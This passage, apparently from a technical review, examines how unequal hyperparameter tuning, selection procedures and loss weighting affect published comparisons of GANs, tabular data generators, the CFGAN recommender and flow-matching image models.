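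A reviewer also asked what would have happened if the search had started from each method's recommended settings, since the WGAN-GP paper had reported one set that worked in many experiments. Most random draws from wide ranges fall far from such known good values. Lucic and colleagues reply in the published version that starting from recommended settings has its own bias, because the community has tuned popular models for longer.

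Two details of the selection procedure affect the scores. Every five epochs (passes through the training data), the team calculated FID between 10,000 generated images and 10,000 test images, and it kept the lowest value from each run. It also used the same test images to choose a configuration and to report that configuration's score. The procedure was the same for every model, but a model whose FID fluctuates during training gains more from keeping the lowest value than a steady one does. CIFAR-10 runs lasted 100 epochs, so each had 20 FID measurements to choose from, compared with four for each MNIST run.

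The paper also leaves unclear which search produced the winners in the table. The team first writes that it selected them from the wide search, but later writes that it retrained the best models from the narrow ranges. This could matter for WGAN-GP because the narrow ranges allow only one discriminator update per generator update, while in later experiments models with a gradient penalty benefited from five.

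### Normalisation and a second architecture

A year later, several members of the same team answered some of these objections in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2019). The study used larger images and two architectures. SNDCGAN is a plain convolutional network, and ResNet19 has shortcut connections that carry values past groups of layers. The data sets were CIFAR-10, CelebA-HQ-128 (sharper pictures of faces) and LSUN-Bedroom (about three million photographs of bedrooms).

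The search began with 24 combinations of values from earlier papers, which partly answers the complaint about recommended settings. The team then used Bayesian optimisation to select 240 more, 120 with one discriminator update per generator update and 120 with five. It trained models with five seeds and took the median FID. Because the team could not try every combination of choices, it varied one choice at a time, first the normalisation or penalty, then the loss, then the architecture.

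Spectral normalisation was the most useful choice. It divides each weight matrix in the discriminator by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector, which limits how steeply the output can change. In one experiment, a practitioner using the non-saturating loss and a gradient penalty had to try at least six configurations to reach an FID below 100, while two were enough to get a better result with spectral normalisation. Batch normalisation in the discriminator made the scores worse. Combining a penalty with normalisation helped further, but the gains were fairly small for the computing power they took.

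Changing the loss mattered less. Kurach and colleagues found that spectral normalisation improved image quality with the non-saturating, Wasserstein and least-squares losses alike, and they recommended the non-saturating loss as the default. Qin, Mitra and Wonka (2018) offer an explanation in *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* Limiting the discriminator's steepness also confines its outputs to a small interval of the loss function, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a small enough interval. Losses with very different formulas then train the networks in effectively the same way. This explanation fits the 2019 results better than the 2018 ones, because several of the GANs tested in 2018 had no such limit.

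Both architectures did much better with normalisation, so the general advice held, but the ranking of the architectures did not. For each case, the table shows the best of the 24 published combinations, with the median FID over five seeds and the best seed's FID in brackets.

| Data set | Normalisation in the discriminator | SNDCGAN | ResNet19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ-128 | None | 66.4 (63.1) | 43.7 (39.1) |
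| CelebA-HQ-128 | Spectral for SNDCGAN, layer for ResNet19 | 31.1 (29.1) | 32.5 (28.5) |
| LSUN-Bedroom | None | 180.4 (160.1) | 161.0 (119.6) |
| LSUN-Bedroom | Spectral for both | 63.5 (58.1) | 70.3 (48.9) |

ResNet19 leads on both data sets without normalisation, but SNDCGAN has the lower median on both when normalisation is used, though by only 1.3 points on faces. ResNet19 would lead again if researchers reported the best seed instead of the median. On bedrooms, its median and best seed are 21 points apart, so the choice of summary matters more than the choice of architecture. The best normaliser also depends on the network. On faces, ResNet19 does best with layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer separately for each image.

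Models given the same number of trials could still receive different amounts of training. The study fixed the number of discriminator updates, at 100,000 for faces and bedrooms, so a model with five discriminator updates per generator update trained its generator only 20,000 times. Kurach and colleagues report that models with a gradient penalty tend to benefit from this ratio and would probably have improved with another 100,000 steps. These models might have ranked higher in a longer experiment. Calculating the penalty also makes the same number of steps take longer.

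### Details that papers left out

When Kurach and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier results, they found that papers calculated FID in different ways. Some compared 50,000 generated images with the training set, while others compared 5,000 or 10,000 with the test set, and the scores could differ by more than 10%. They also found that papers rarely explained exactly how the LSUN photographs were cropped or enlarged, so two results on that data set might not be comparable.

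Descriptions of networks were also incomplete. A paper might name a ResNet without giving the order of layers inside each block, the number of filters or the point at which the image changes size. Published code sometimes differed from the algorithm in the paper, and when there was no code, the team had to guess. Some GPU operations introduced randomness even when the seed and data order were fixed, and switching these operations off often made training about ten times slower.

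The team tested how much such details matter by comparing its ResNet for CIFAR-10 with an earlier public implementation. It found six differences, including the generator's output function, the method of pooling the discriminator's output and a small constant in batch normalisation. Most had little effect when the team changed them one at a time, but changing the width of the hidden layers in the discriminator's blocks gave the worst FID. The first block receives only three colour channels, so matching its hidden width to its input creates a bottleneck. Also redesigning that block removed the problem. Many omitted details may therefore be harmless, but a reader can't know in advance which ones are, and this test covered only one network on one data set.

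### Repeating the same search twenty times

Image studies have to estimate quality from a sample of an unknown distribution. O'Brien, Groh and Dubey (2018), in *Evaluating Generative Adversarial Networks on Explicitly Parameterized Distributions*, avoided this by training 16 GAN variants on data from six known distributions, such as the Gaussian and the exponential, with 16 to 128 dimensions and 1,000 to 100,000 training examples. They used small networks and a grid of 15 settings (three learning rates times five layer widths). They ran the grid 20 times with new random starting weights and counted how many settings came first at least once.

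With 128 dimensions, the number of settings that won at least once varied widely. For WGAN on 1,000 Gaussian examples, it was 14 under the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For LSGAN on 1,000 examples from the Laplace distribution, it was only two. If all 15 settings were equally good and the winner were random, about 11 would win at least once in 20 searches. Many of the published counts are close to that, so a researcher who ran the grid once and reported the "best" layer width would often have been reporting noise. Some caution is warranted because four of the 864 counts are 16 or 17, more than the 15 settings described.

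The rankings also changed with the size of the training set and the measure used. On data from the beta distribution, WGAN-GP rose from 14th of 16 to first under the Jensen-Shannon divergence when the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. On 100,000 Gaussian examples, it ranked near the bottom by Jensen-Shannon divergence but first by Wasserstein distance. O'Brien and colleagues warn against ranking the models because the differences are sometimes marginal.

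However, they estimated each dimension's distribution separately and assumed that the dimensions were independent, so a generator that matched every dimension but got the relationships between them wrong could still score well. The networks had four layers and trained for 25 epochs, so the exact counts probably do not carry over to image generators.

### Recent image models

An equal-budget search estimates which method will probably score better after a given number of trials, within one search space and on one network. It provides little evidence about other networks, and it cannot identify which part of a winning method is responsible for its better score. Later benchmarks have equalised factors other than the tuning budget, and nobody appears to have run a similarly broad equal-budget search for recent diffusion and flow models, or for modernised GANs such as R3GAN.

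Kang, Shin and Park (2022), in *StudioGAN*, implemented 30 GANs in one software library and retrained representative ones with the same data processing and evaluation. This removes differences that papers often don't report. Most GAN papers did not name the method used to resize training images, and the team had to read the original code to learn that many used a method that degrades the images. The ranking again depended on the data, and StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 were harder to train than BigGAN when images varied greatly between classes. For diffusion models, the team ran its own evaluation on official implementations, so each model kept whatever tuning its creators had given it.

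*Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) compares eight recent image models from public checkpoints, without retraining them. It matches the number of sampling steps and tests each model both at a guidance scale of 7 and at the value its creators reported. With 25 steps and the reported values, RAE has an FID of 2.61 and Improved MeanFlow has 5.62. At a guidance scale of 7, the order reverses, with RAE at 11.60 and Improved MeanFlow at 6.20. The shared setting was close to Improved MeanFlow's reported value of 6 but far from RAE's 1.42. Comparing models at the same setting is therefore different from comparing them after equal tuning. Tuning the guidance scale equally for each model would take fairly little compute, because it needs no new training.

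## Re-tuning published generators of tabular and recommendation data

Generators of table rows usually train faster than image generators, so researchers can tune them more thoroughly. Kindji, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues (2025), in *Tabular Data Generation Models*, compared four neural generators at default settings, after an extensive search, and after a short, time-limited search. TabSyn, a diffusion model, had the best median score at default settings and after the extensive search, but came third after the short one.

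### Models, data sets and search spaces

TVAE is a VAE for table rows, and CTGAN is a GAN based on WGAN. TabDDPM converts the table's columns to numbers and runs diffusion on them. TabSyn first trains a VAE built from transformers and then runs diffusion on the VAE's latent variables. The benchmark also includes SMOTE, which has no neural network and creates a row by interpolating between a real row and one of its nearest neighbours.

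The 16 data sets range from Insurance, with 669 training rows, to Covertype, with 290,505, and cover subjects such as incomes, house prices and particle physics. The team used 3-fold cross-validation, repeating the experiment on three different splits, or folds, of each data set. It tuned every neural model separately on each fold, with 300 trials per search, or 100 for TabSyn, for a total of up to 48,000 trials. The team used a form of Bayesian optimisation and stopped unpromising trials early.

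The search minimised C2ST (0.5 is ideal). The team selected each winner on validation data and then scored it on separate test data, using five generated tables per fold.

Kindji and colleagues publish the full search spaces, which include learning rates, batch sizes and network depth and width. Even this large search left some choices untested, and those choices differed between models. For TVAE and CTGAN, the search covered six ways of encoding numerical columns, whereas TabDDPM and TabSyn each kept a single encoding. The search also covered a loss weight for TVAE, with values of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, whereas the team fixed the maximum and minimum of β, the loss weight in TabSyn's VAE, at 0.01 and 0.00001.

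### Scores under three tuning budgets

The table gives the median C2ST over all data sets and folds, with the range of the middle half of the scores in brackets.

| Model | Default settings | Extensive tuning | Limited budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabSyn | 0.71 (0.63–0.86) | 0.64 (0.59–0.80) | 0.81 (0.72–0.88) |
| TabDDPM | 0.77 (0.65–0.86) | 0.67 (0.63–0.78) | 0.72 (0.63–0.83) |
| TVAE | 0.98 (0.96–1.00) | 0.81 (0.74–0.88) | 0.80 (0.70–0.92) |
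| CTGAN | 0.99 (0.93–1.00) | 0.83 (0.71–0.90) | 0.85 (0.70–0.89) |

The classifier recognises rows from TVAE and CTGAN almost perfectly when both generators use their default settings. If a team compared a tuned TabSyn with an untuned TVAE, the classifier's median scores would be 0.64 and 0.98, a gap of 0.34. Tuning TVAE as well lowers its median to 0.81 and the gap to 0.17, so unequal tuning accounts for half of TabSyn's apparent advantage.

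Unequal tuning can also reverse the order of the two diffusion models. TabSyn leads when both use default settings, scoring 0.71 to TabDDPM's 0.77 (lower is better), and when both are extensively tuned, scoring 0.64 to 0.67. But a tuned TabDDPM beats TabSyn at its default settings. A team that tuned only TabDDPM could therefore report a win over TabSyn using only correct scores, and could justify leaving TabSyn untuned by citing its creators' claim that it needs no tuning.

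These differences are less certain than they appear from the medians. Kindji and colleagues tested them by ranking the models on each data set and comparing the average ranks. Tuning significantly improved TVAE and CTGAN, but the gains for TabDDPM and TabSyn were not significant. After extensive tuning, TabSyn was significantly better than every other generator except TabDDPM. With 16 data sets, such a test can easily miss a modest gain, so tuning may still help diffusion models.

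The large gains for TVAE and CTGAN also have more than one cause. Both models originally encode numerical columns by grouping values into clusters. The winning configurations mostly used encodings based on a value's position in the column's distribution instead, with some randomness to spread out repeated values. For TVAE, they also used loss weights of 2 and 3 more often than 0.5 and 1. Because the search changed everything at once, the benchmark cannot separate the effects of the encoding, the loss weight and the network size. A paper that names "TVAE" as its baseline without specifying the encoding omits a choice that may matter a great deal.

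A generator could also lower its C2ST by copying training rows, so the team measured the share of generated rows that were closer to the training data than to the test data. The median share rose only from 0.61 to 0.63 for TVAE and from 0.60 to 0.63 for CTGAN, so copying does not explain their improvement overall. On the very small Insurance data set, however, both models had a share of 0.92, and the team concluded that they had overfitted. SMOTE had a median share of 0.97, which makes it unsuitable for protecting privacy.

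### Why TabSyn fell to third place

The short search gave each model 50 trials of at most 20 minutes each. TabSyn spent 10 minutes on its VAE and 10 on its diffusion model. Its creators recommend training the VAE for 4,000 epochs, but on Adult, a census data set, 10 minutes allowed only about 560. TabSyn's median rose to 0.81, worse than its score without tuning. This worse result therefore seems to reflect unfinished training more than poor hyperparameters.

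TabSyn might have stayed ahead if the same time had been used differently. Fifty 20-minute trials take almost 17 hours. Training the extensively tuned TabSyn on Adult took about 84 minutes, so that time would have allowed eleven complete runs. Even when every model gets an equal budget, researchers must decide how to divide it between trying more configurations and training each one for longer, and their choice can suit some models better than others.

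Third-place TabSyn is also nearly tied with TVAE, whose median is only 0.01 better. Kindji and colleagues report that the diffusion models had no significant advantage over the simpler ones under this limit, and conclude that a generator's superiority depends partly on the computing effort behind it.

Equal computing time favours small models because they need less memory, so more of their trials can run on one GPU at once. In the extensive search, eight GPUs ran 64 trials of TVAE or CTGAN at once but only 16 of TabSyn. Which model had the larger budget also depends on whether one counts trials or time. TabDDPM had three times as many trials as TabSyn in that search, but its tuning took a median of 18 minutes on those eight GPUs, compared with about two hours for TabSyn.

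The limited search also benefited from the extensive one. The team narrowed the search spaces to the values that had most often performed best on the same 16 data sets, so 50 trials on an unfamiliar data set might do less well. It also removed the cap on epochs, and TabDDPM sometimes trained for more steps in 20 minutes than it had in the extensive search. TVAE reached 0.80 after the limited search and 0.81 after the extensive one, but the limited search relied on what the extensive search had found in 300 trials, so these scores don't show that 50 trials alone would have been enough.

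### Order by data set and by metric

Results differ widely between data sets, which the medians do not show. In Kindji and colleagues' scores after extensive tuning, TabSyn beats TabDDPM on eight data sets, loses on five and ties on three. CTGAN is the best neural model on Abalone and Black Friday, and TabSyn is the worst of the four on Diamonds, at 0.87 against TabDDPM's 0.71.

The comparison between the tuned TabSyn and TabDDPM depends too heavily on one data set, Covertype, to support a general ranking. Averaged over all 16 data sets, TabSyn leads with 0.693 to TabDDPM's 0.708 (lower is better), but without Covertype, TabDDPM leads with 0.692 to TabSyn's 0.697. On Covertype itself, TabSyn scores 0.63 and TabDDPM 0.94, but the team tuned TabSyn on a smaller sample of the data set, with 27,500 training rows, to save time. If the final test also used the smaller sample, the classifier had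 fewer rows from which to learn to tell real from synthetic data, which may have improved TabSyn's score.

The ranking of generators also depends on the metric. The team trained a predictor on the synthetic rows and tested it on real ones, where a higher score is better. At default settings, TVAE's median score was 0.65 and TabSyn's was 0.57, the reverse of their order on C2ST. *A Unified Framework for Tabular Generative Modeling* (2026) lists the difficulty of choosing hyperparameters on several metrics as a weakness of current approaches.

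In the abstract of the earlier preprint, Kindji and colleagues reported that the diffusion models' advantage was not significant under an equal GPU budget. The August 2025 version has the same medians but makes this point only in the body of the paper, and its abstract describes the gains from tuning as substantial, "particularly for diffusion-based models". Their table does not support that emphasis, because the median C2ST improved more for TVAE (0.17) and CTGAN (0.16) than for TabDDPM (0.10) and TabSyn (0.07).

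### Matching some settings but not others

Researchers can give all methods the same values for the settings they share instead of tuning each one. Nasution (2026), in *Understanding Latent Flow Models for Tabular Data Synthesis*, did this when comparing flow models with older generators on seven data sets, five of them from national censuses. The flow models use TabSyn's VAE and learn to generate its latent variables.

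The study first compares eight versions of the flow model. They combine four prediction targets (the velocity, the noise, the clean latent variables, and the score, which points towards denser regions of the data) with two ways of mixing data and noise during training. All eight share the same VAE, network and training budget, so this comparison is well controlled. Their average error in single-column distributions ranged from 1.23% to 1.96%. Nasution then chose two versions to compare with other generators. One learns the velocity along straight paths between noise and data, and the other predicts the clean latent variables along the paths used in diffusion models.

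For TVAE, CTGAN and a normalising flow (a generator made of invertible steps), Nasution set the batch size to 4,096, the learning rate to 0.001 and the maximum training length to 10,000 epochs wherever the software allowed it. Nasution left all other settings of these baselines at the software's defaults. The networks were roughly similar in size. On the Canadian census, the flow models had about 10.7 million parameters, CTGAN 11.5 million, TVAE 12.5 million and the normalising flow 17.1 million. Nasution did not rerun TabDDPM or TabSyn, but took their scores from *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (Nasution, Eijkelboom and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same evaluation protocol.

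| Model | Error in single columns | Error in pairs of columns | How Nasution set it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, velocity | 1.23% | 2.65% | Chosen from eight versions |
| Flow, clean latent variables | 1.26% | 2.49% | Chosen from eight versions |
| TabSyn | 1.24% | 2.66% | Scores from the earlier paper |
| TVAE | 11.49% | 21.36% | Shared settings matched, others default |
| CTGAN | 14.90% | 24.81% | Shared settings matched, others default |
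| TabDDPM | 17.09% | 27.63% | Scores from the earlier paper |

Matching the shared settings may have harmed some baselines, because a value that is standard for the new method can be unusual for a baseline. In the benchmark by Kindji and colleagues, the search for TVAE covered batch sizes of 100, 500 and 2,000, and it chose 100 so often that the team dropped the other two from the short search. Nasution's batch size of 4,096 is about 40 times larger. It may not be a bad choice here, since the two studies use different software and training lengths, but nobody tested it against alternatives.

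Tuning might also narrow the gap considerably. Kindji and colleagues measured the same kind of error in single columns and found that extensive tuning reduced the median from about 9% to 5% for TVAE and from 12% to 3% for CTGAN. In their benchmark, TabDDPM had an error of about 2% at its default settings, far better than TVAE or CTGAN, but in Nasution's table it is worse than both. The data sets differ, and the census tables consist mostly of categories, so the settings may not explain this reversal, and neither study can identify the cause.

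Selection slightly favours the flow models, because Nasution chose two of the eight versions after seeing results on the same seven data sets, while each baseline had only one configuration. This cannot explain a tenfold difference from TVAE, but it matters in the comparison with TabSyn, where the scores are almost equal. If Nasution had chosen the version that learns the velocity along diffusion paths, the error in single columns would have been 1.96%, clearly worse than TabSyn's 1.24%. The figures support Nasution's description of the flow models as competitive with TabSyn, not better.

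The paper also doesn't give the value of λ(t), which weights the noise levels in the loss for predicting the clean latent variables, in either the description of the method or the table of training hyperparameters. The version with the lowest error in pairs of columns uses this loss. The same table describes the VAE's weight β as adaptive and gradually increasing but gives no numbers. Nasution released the code, so a reader can look for the values there.

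### The replication of CFGAN

Benchmarks of this kind compare methods afresh without trying to reproduce the scores in each method's original paper. In *An Evaluation Study of Generative Adversarial Networks for Collaborative Filtering*, Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and Cremonesi (2022) tried to reproduce the original scores of CFGAN, a GAN that recommends items such as films, and also compared it afresh with other methods. In CFGAN's user-based form, the generator scores every item a user might like, and the system recommends the highest-scoring items. The item-based form generates each item's scores across all users.

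The original CFGAN paper, published in 2018, gave no rule for deciding when to stop training. Its code included fixed hyperparameters for CFGAN, but neither the baselines nor the code for tuning any of the methods. The search space described in the paper had more than 300 million combinations, too many for anyone to repeat the search. For the Ciao data set, the code trained a different variant of CFGAN from the one named in the paper, and the paper did not explain how to recreate the reduced version of the data. Pérez Maurera and colleagues asked the original team about this but got no reply.

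They also found that the model in the experiments differed from the paper's general design, in which the generator receives random noise and a condition (information about the user or item). In the experiments, the generator received no noise, and the condition was the user's or item's real interaction record, which is also what the generator has to produce. It could therefore do well by copying its input, like a simple autoencoder. The original paper reported removing the noise but did not discuss how these changes would affect learning.

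Pérez Maurera and colleagues first ran the original code 30 times on each data set. They measured NDCG, which is higher when the items a user really chose appear near the top of the list. On MovieLens 1M, a set of about a million film ratings, the average was 0.4035 (standard deviation 0.0016), while the original paper reported 0.4060. On the smaller MovieLens 100K, the average was 0.4207 and the published score was 0.4330. The published scores are 1.6 and 2.6 standard deviations above these averages, about what one would expect from the best of 10 runs and the best of 100 runs, respectively. Differences in software could also explain the gaps, which are small in practical terms.

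The team then tuned CFGAN and a set of simpler methods in the same way, with 50 trials of Bayesian optimisation for each. It used the evaluation framework from *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019). The search covered CFGAN's network sizes, learning rates, regularisation, batch sizes and variant-specific settings. Training stopped when the validation score no longer improved. The table shows the results on MovieLens 1M.

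| Method | NDCG |
|---|---|
| EASE R, a linear autoencoder, tuned | 0.419 |
| SLIM, a linear model, tuned | 0.412 |
| CFGAN, item-based, as published | 0.406 |
| CFGAN, item-based, average of 30 runs of the original code | 0.404 |
| Nearest neighbours among users, tuned | 0.389 |
| Best re-tuned CFGAN, a user-based variant | 0.380 |
| The published item-based variant, re-tuned | 0.297 |
| Most popular items for everyone | 0.194 |

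Three simple methods beat every re-tuned CFGAN, and two of them also beat the score in the original paper. EASE R trained in seconds, while CFGAN took 25 to 40 minutes. The original paper favoured the item-based variant in the table, but after re-tuning it was the worst of the six CFGAN variants and a user-based variant was the best. CFGAN did better on some other measures, and one item-based variant recommended a wider range of items than EASE R.

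The new search missed a much better configuration of CFGAN. The published variant scored 0.404 with its original hyperparameters but 0.297 with those found in 50 trials. Early stopping explains little of the drop, because the score without it was still only 0.311. Fifty trials is a small search for a model with separate settings for two networks. The comparison with nearest neighbours is therefore open to doubt, since CFGAN's original configuration beats them. The results for EASE R and SLIM are more secure because both beat even CFGAN's published score.

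The team also tested the unexplained design choices by changing each one separately and tuning each new version. Adding noise made almost no difference to a user-based variant, whose score stayed between 0.359 and 0.365, but the largest amount of noise cut the item-based variant's score from 0.297 to 0.147. Replacing the real record with a plain identifier of the user or item lowered the scores even more, to 0.111 and 0.051, well below those from recommending the most popular items to everyone. This suggests that CFGAN's accuracy depended on receiving the record it was supposed to generate, although a different network might make better use of an identifier.

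A benchmark would have given CFGAN a score and a rank, but probably would not have revealed the missing noise or the unusual condition, because the original code runs reliably. In a replication, researchers can trace a published claim to the code behind it and test which choices the result depends on. Pérez Maurera and colleagues could therefore separate two findings that a single ranking would merge: the original code gives roughly the published scores, but CFGAN does not beat well-tuned simple methods.

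One replication cannot show how common such problems are, but *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) also found poorly tuned baselines, which suggests that CFGAN was not an isolated case. *Eval4DiRec* (2026) provides a common evaluation framework, with public code and data, for newer diffusion-based recommenders.

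## Experiments that change only the loss or its weights

When a search changes a model's network, data encoding and loss weights together, as the re-tuning of TVAE did, nobody can tell which change improved the score. To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers train the same network several times, changing only the loss or its weights. Such experiments on diffusion and flow models have changed FID severalfold and altered which kind of model looks best.

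### One error with three weights

A noisy training image z mixes a clean image x with Gaussian noise ε, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean image):

z = t × x + (1 − t) × ε

The velocity is v = x − ε. Since z and t are known, an estimate of any one of the clean image, the noise and the velocity determines the other two. An estimate x̂ of the clean image gives

v̂ = (x̂ − z)/(1 − t)

ε̂ = (z − t × x̂)/(1 − t)

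The true velocity and noise satisfy the same equations with x in place of x̂. Subtracting the true values cancels z:

v̂ − v = (x̂ − x)/(1 − t)

ε̂ − ε = −t × (x̂ − x)/(1 − t)

*Training Flow Matching* squares both sides, which turns every version of the loss into the squared error on the clean image times a weight that depends only on t.

| Loss measured on | Weight on the clean-image error | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
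|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Velocity | 1/(1 − t)² | 1.23 | 4 | 100 |
| Noise | t²/(1 − t)² | 0.012 | 1 | 81 |

Between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9, the weight grows 81-fold for the velocity loss and 6,561-fold for the noise loss. The two weights are almost equal for nearly clean images and differ mainly for very noisy ones, where the noise loss's weight is close to zero.

Researchers can choose the network's output separately from the loss. For example, the network can output a clean image, which the researcher converts to a velocity before calculating the error. With three possible outputs and three possible losses, there are nine combinations.

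All nine have the same ideal solution, the average of the clean images that could have produced a given z, because multiplying the squared error at each noise level by a positive weight does not change where its minimum is. But a real network uses the same parameters at every noise level, so an update that reduces the error at one level can increase it at another, and the weights determine which errors training reduces at the expense of others.

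Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2025) observed this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching*. They measured denoising accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, where higher is better. Compared with the ordinary velocity loss, a weight of 1/(0.5 − t)², which emphasizes half-noisy images, raised PSNR slightly at t = 0.6, from 23.54 to 23.56, but lowered it at t = 0.1, from 14.39 to 13.93. FID worsened from 3.90 to 9.05.

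They also trained ten separate networks with the unweighted clean-image loss, each on a tenth of the noise levels. At t = 0.9, these reached 32.98 decibels, compared with 32.67 for a single network with the same loss and 33.02 for a single network with the velocity loss. Training separate networks therefore removed most of the harm from the unweighted loss at that noise level. The effect on generated images is less clear because the paper is inconsistent. The text describes the ten networks' FID as comparable to the standard model's, but the appendix lists 20.81 for the ten networks and 3.90 for the standard model.

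### Results on CIFAR-10 and CelebA

*Training Flow Matching*, a 2026 paper by the same four researchers, covers all nine combinations on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA faces of 64 × 64 pixels. Every run used a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions, with shortcuts for fine detail. All runs on a given data set had the same starting parameters, batch size and number of epochs, and sampled t uniformly during training. The table gives the FID between 50,000 generated images and 50,000 training images.

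| Data set | Network's output | Weight 1 | Weight 1/(1 − t)² | Weight t²/(1 − t)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean image | 16.02 | 4.89 | 4.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Velocity | 10.29 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 20.02 | 6.30 | 7.15 |
| CelebA | Clean image | 19.87 | 14.54 | 12.11 |
| CelebA | Velocity | 18.83 | 4.45 | 3.97 |
| CelebA | Noise | 95.02 | 659.05 | 681.05 |

When the network outputs a clean image or a velocity, the noise weight is best on both data sets, followed by the velocity weight, and equal weights are clearly worse. The team also tried 1/t², the weight implied by the usual way of training networks to restore photographs. It emphasises the noisiest images and gave FIDs between 71 and 206.

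The choice of loss weights can reverse a comparison between predicting the clean image and predicting the noise. Researchers normally measure the loss on whatever the network outputs, so changing the output also changes the weight. On CIFAR-10, noise prediction then looks far better, with a score of 7.15 against 16.02 for clean-image prediction. But when both use the same weight, clean-image prediction does better at all three weights, with scores of 16.02 against 20.02, 4.89 against 6.30 and 4.60 against 7.15. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the advantage in the first comparison to predicting noise rather than to the weight.

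The paper's text overstates some of the results in its tables. It says that the noise weight reaches top performance for every output, but with noise as the output, the velocity weight is better on CIFAR-10 and equal weights are the least bad on CelebA. The paper also reports that models with better denoising accuracy have better FIDs. On CelebA, however, the model with noise as its output and the noise weight has a PSNR of 35.41 at t = 0.9, slightly above the standard velocity model's 35.33, but an FID of 681 against 4.45. Converting predicted noise to a clean image involves dividing by t, so small errors become enormous at the start of generation, when t is close to 0, and high accuracy on nearly clean images cannot make up for them.

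Each combination has only one FID, so the small lead of the noise weight over the velocity weight (3.71 versus 3.90) is less certain than the large gap between either of them and equal weights. The training settings came from standard flow matching, which predicts velocity. The experiment therefore measures the effect of changing only the loss, and another combination might do better with its own learning rate.

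*Training Flow Matching* offers a statistical reason for emphasising nearly clean images. When measurements differ in reliability, the standard remedy is to weight each squared error by the inverse of its variance. A nearly clean image leaves little doubt about the original, so its error has a small variance and deserves a large weight. If the data were Gaussian with variance τ², the best weight would be

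w(t) = 1/τ² + t²/(1 − t)²

For τ = 1, this gives 1.01, 2 and 82 at t = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Each value lies between the velocity and noise weights. Real images are not Gaussian, but the experiments are consistent with the exponent. On CIFAR-10, with velocity as the output, replacing 1/(1 − t)² with 1/(1 − t) raised FID from 3.90 to 6.11, and replacing it with 1/(1 − t)³ raised FID to 8.76.

### A different winner with fewer candidates

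The main text of the 2025 paper compares only three weights (1, 1/(1 − t)² and 1/t²) and two outputs (clean image and velocity). The standard velocity model performed best, and Gagneux and colleagues described its weight as the most efficient for denoising. The noise weight appears only in the appendix, for one output on CIFAR-10, where it does slightly better. The 2026 paper includes it in the main comparison and reports that it performs best. Adding this weight changed which one ranked first, but both papers found that equal weights perform poorly.

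The two papers report FIDs that are identical to two decimal places for the combinations they share, so the later paper apparently reuses the earlier one's trained models. The two papers therefore do not confirm each other independently.

The 2025 paper adds useful checks. Generating with a simpler equation solver changed the standard model's FID from 3.90 to 4.84 but left the order of six models unchanged. The team also tested whether the poor models failed only in the last steps, where small errors leave visible noise, by stopping generation at t = 0.95 and using a separately trained denoiser to finish the images. FID improved slightly but was still worse than the standard model's, so the weights must also have affected earlier steps.

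### How the network changes the best prediction target

The U-Net results favour predicting velocity, but Li and He (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Back to Basics* with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch as one unit. They trained all nine combinations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Patches were 16 pixels wide for 256 × 256 images and 4 pixels wide for 64 × 64 images. The table gives FIDs after 200 epochs.

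| Image width | Loss measured on | Output: clean image | Output: velocity | Output: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Clean image | 10.14 | 107.55 | 379.21 |
| 256 | Velocity | 8.62 | 96.53 | 372.38 |
| 256 | Noise | 10.45 | 126.88 | 394.58 |
| 64 | Clean image | 5.76 | 6.12 | 6.20 |
| 64 | Velocity | 3.55 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| 64 | Noise | 3.56 | 3.76 | 4.02 |

On the larger images, only clean-image prediction works, and the other prediction targets fail with every loss. On the smaller images, all nine combinations of prediction target and loss work, and the best target depends on the loss. Clean-image prediction is best with the noise loss, scoring 3.56 against 3.76 for the runner-up (lower is better). Velocity prediction is best with the velocity loss, scoring 3.46 against 3.55. These gaps are small enough that another seed might change them.

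Li and He attribute the failures to the structure of images. Natural images vary in relatively few ways compared with their number of pixels, while noise varies independently in every pixel. A network with limited capacity can discard the noise when it predicts the image, but it has to preserve all the noise to predict noise or velocity.

*Training Flow Matching* tested whether larger images are enough to explain the disagreement. With a U-Net on CelebA at 128 × 128 pixels, velocity prediction still beat clean-image prediction, scoring 5.62 against 23.0 (lower is better), so a larger image alone does not cause the failure. The paper then compared the two on CIFAR-10, using vision transformers with three patch sizes. Velocity prediction won with the smallest patches, 12.21 against 19.16, and with the middle size, 30.62 against 35.05. Clean-image prediction won with the largest patches, 79.11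 against 322.08. The data set was the same for all three patch sizes, so the patch size caused the reversal.

The amount and complexity of the data also matter. On synthetic images with a known number of independent features, reducing that number helped clean-image prediction only in networks with large patches or no built-in locality. It did not change which prediction target worked better for the U-Net. But when the team trained the U-Net on few CelebA images, clean-image prediction did much better than velocity prediction. A paper that reports only "a flow model with velocity prediction" therefore omits how the network divides the image and how many examples it learned from, both of which readers need to judge whether the choice was sensible.

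Kim (2026), in *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models*, quantifies the capacity argument. Suppose the network's first layer is a linear projection that reduces a patch of D values to m. The noise in the D − m lost directions has variance 1 per direction and is unrelated to anything the network receives, so the squared error of noise prediction cannot fall below D − m. With D = 768 and m = 128, the limit is 0.833 per value, and a trained transformer had an error of 0.834. The same limit holds for velocity prediction, but clean images can pass through such a layer almost intact. U-Nets avoid the limit because their skip connections carry the full input past the narrow layers.

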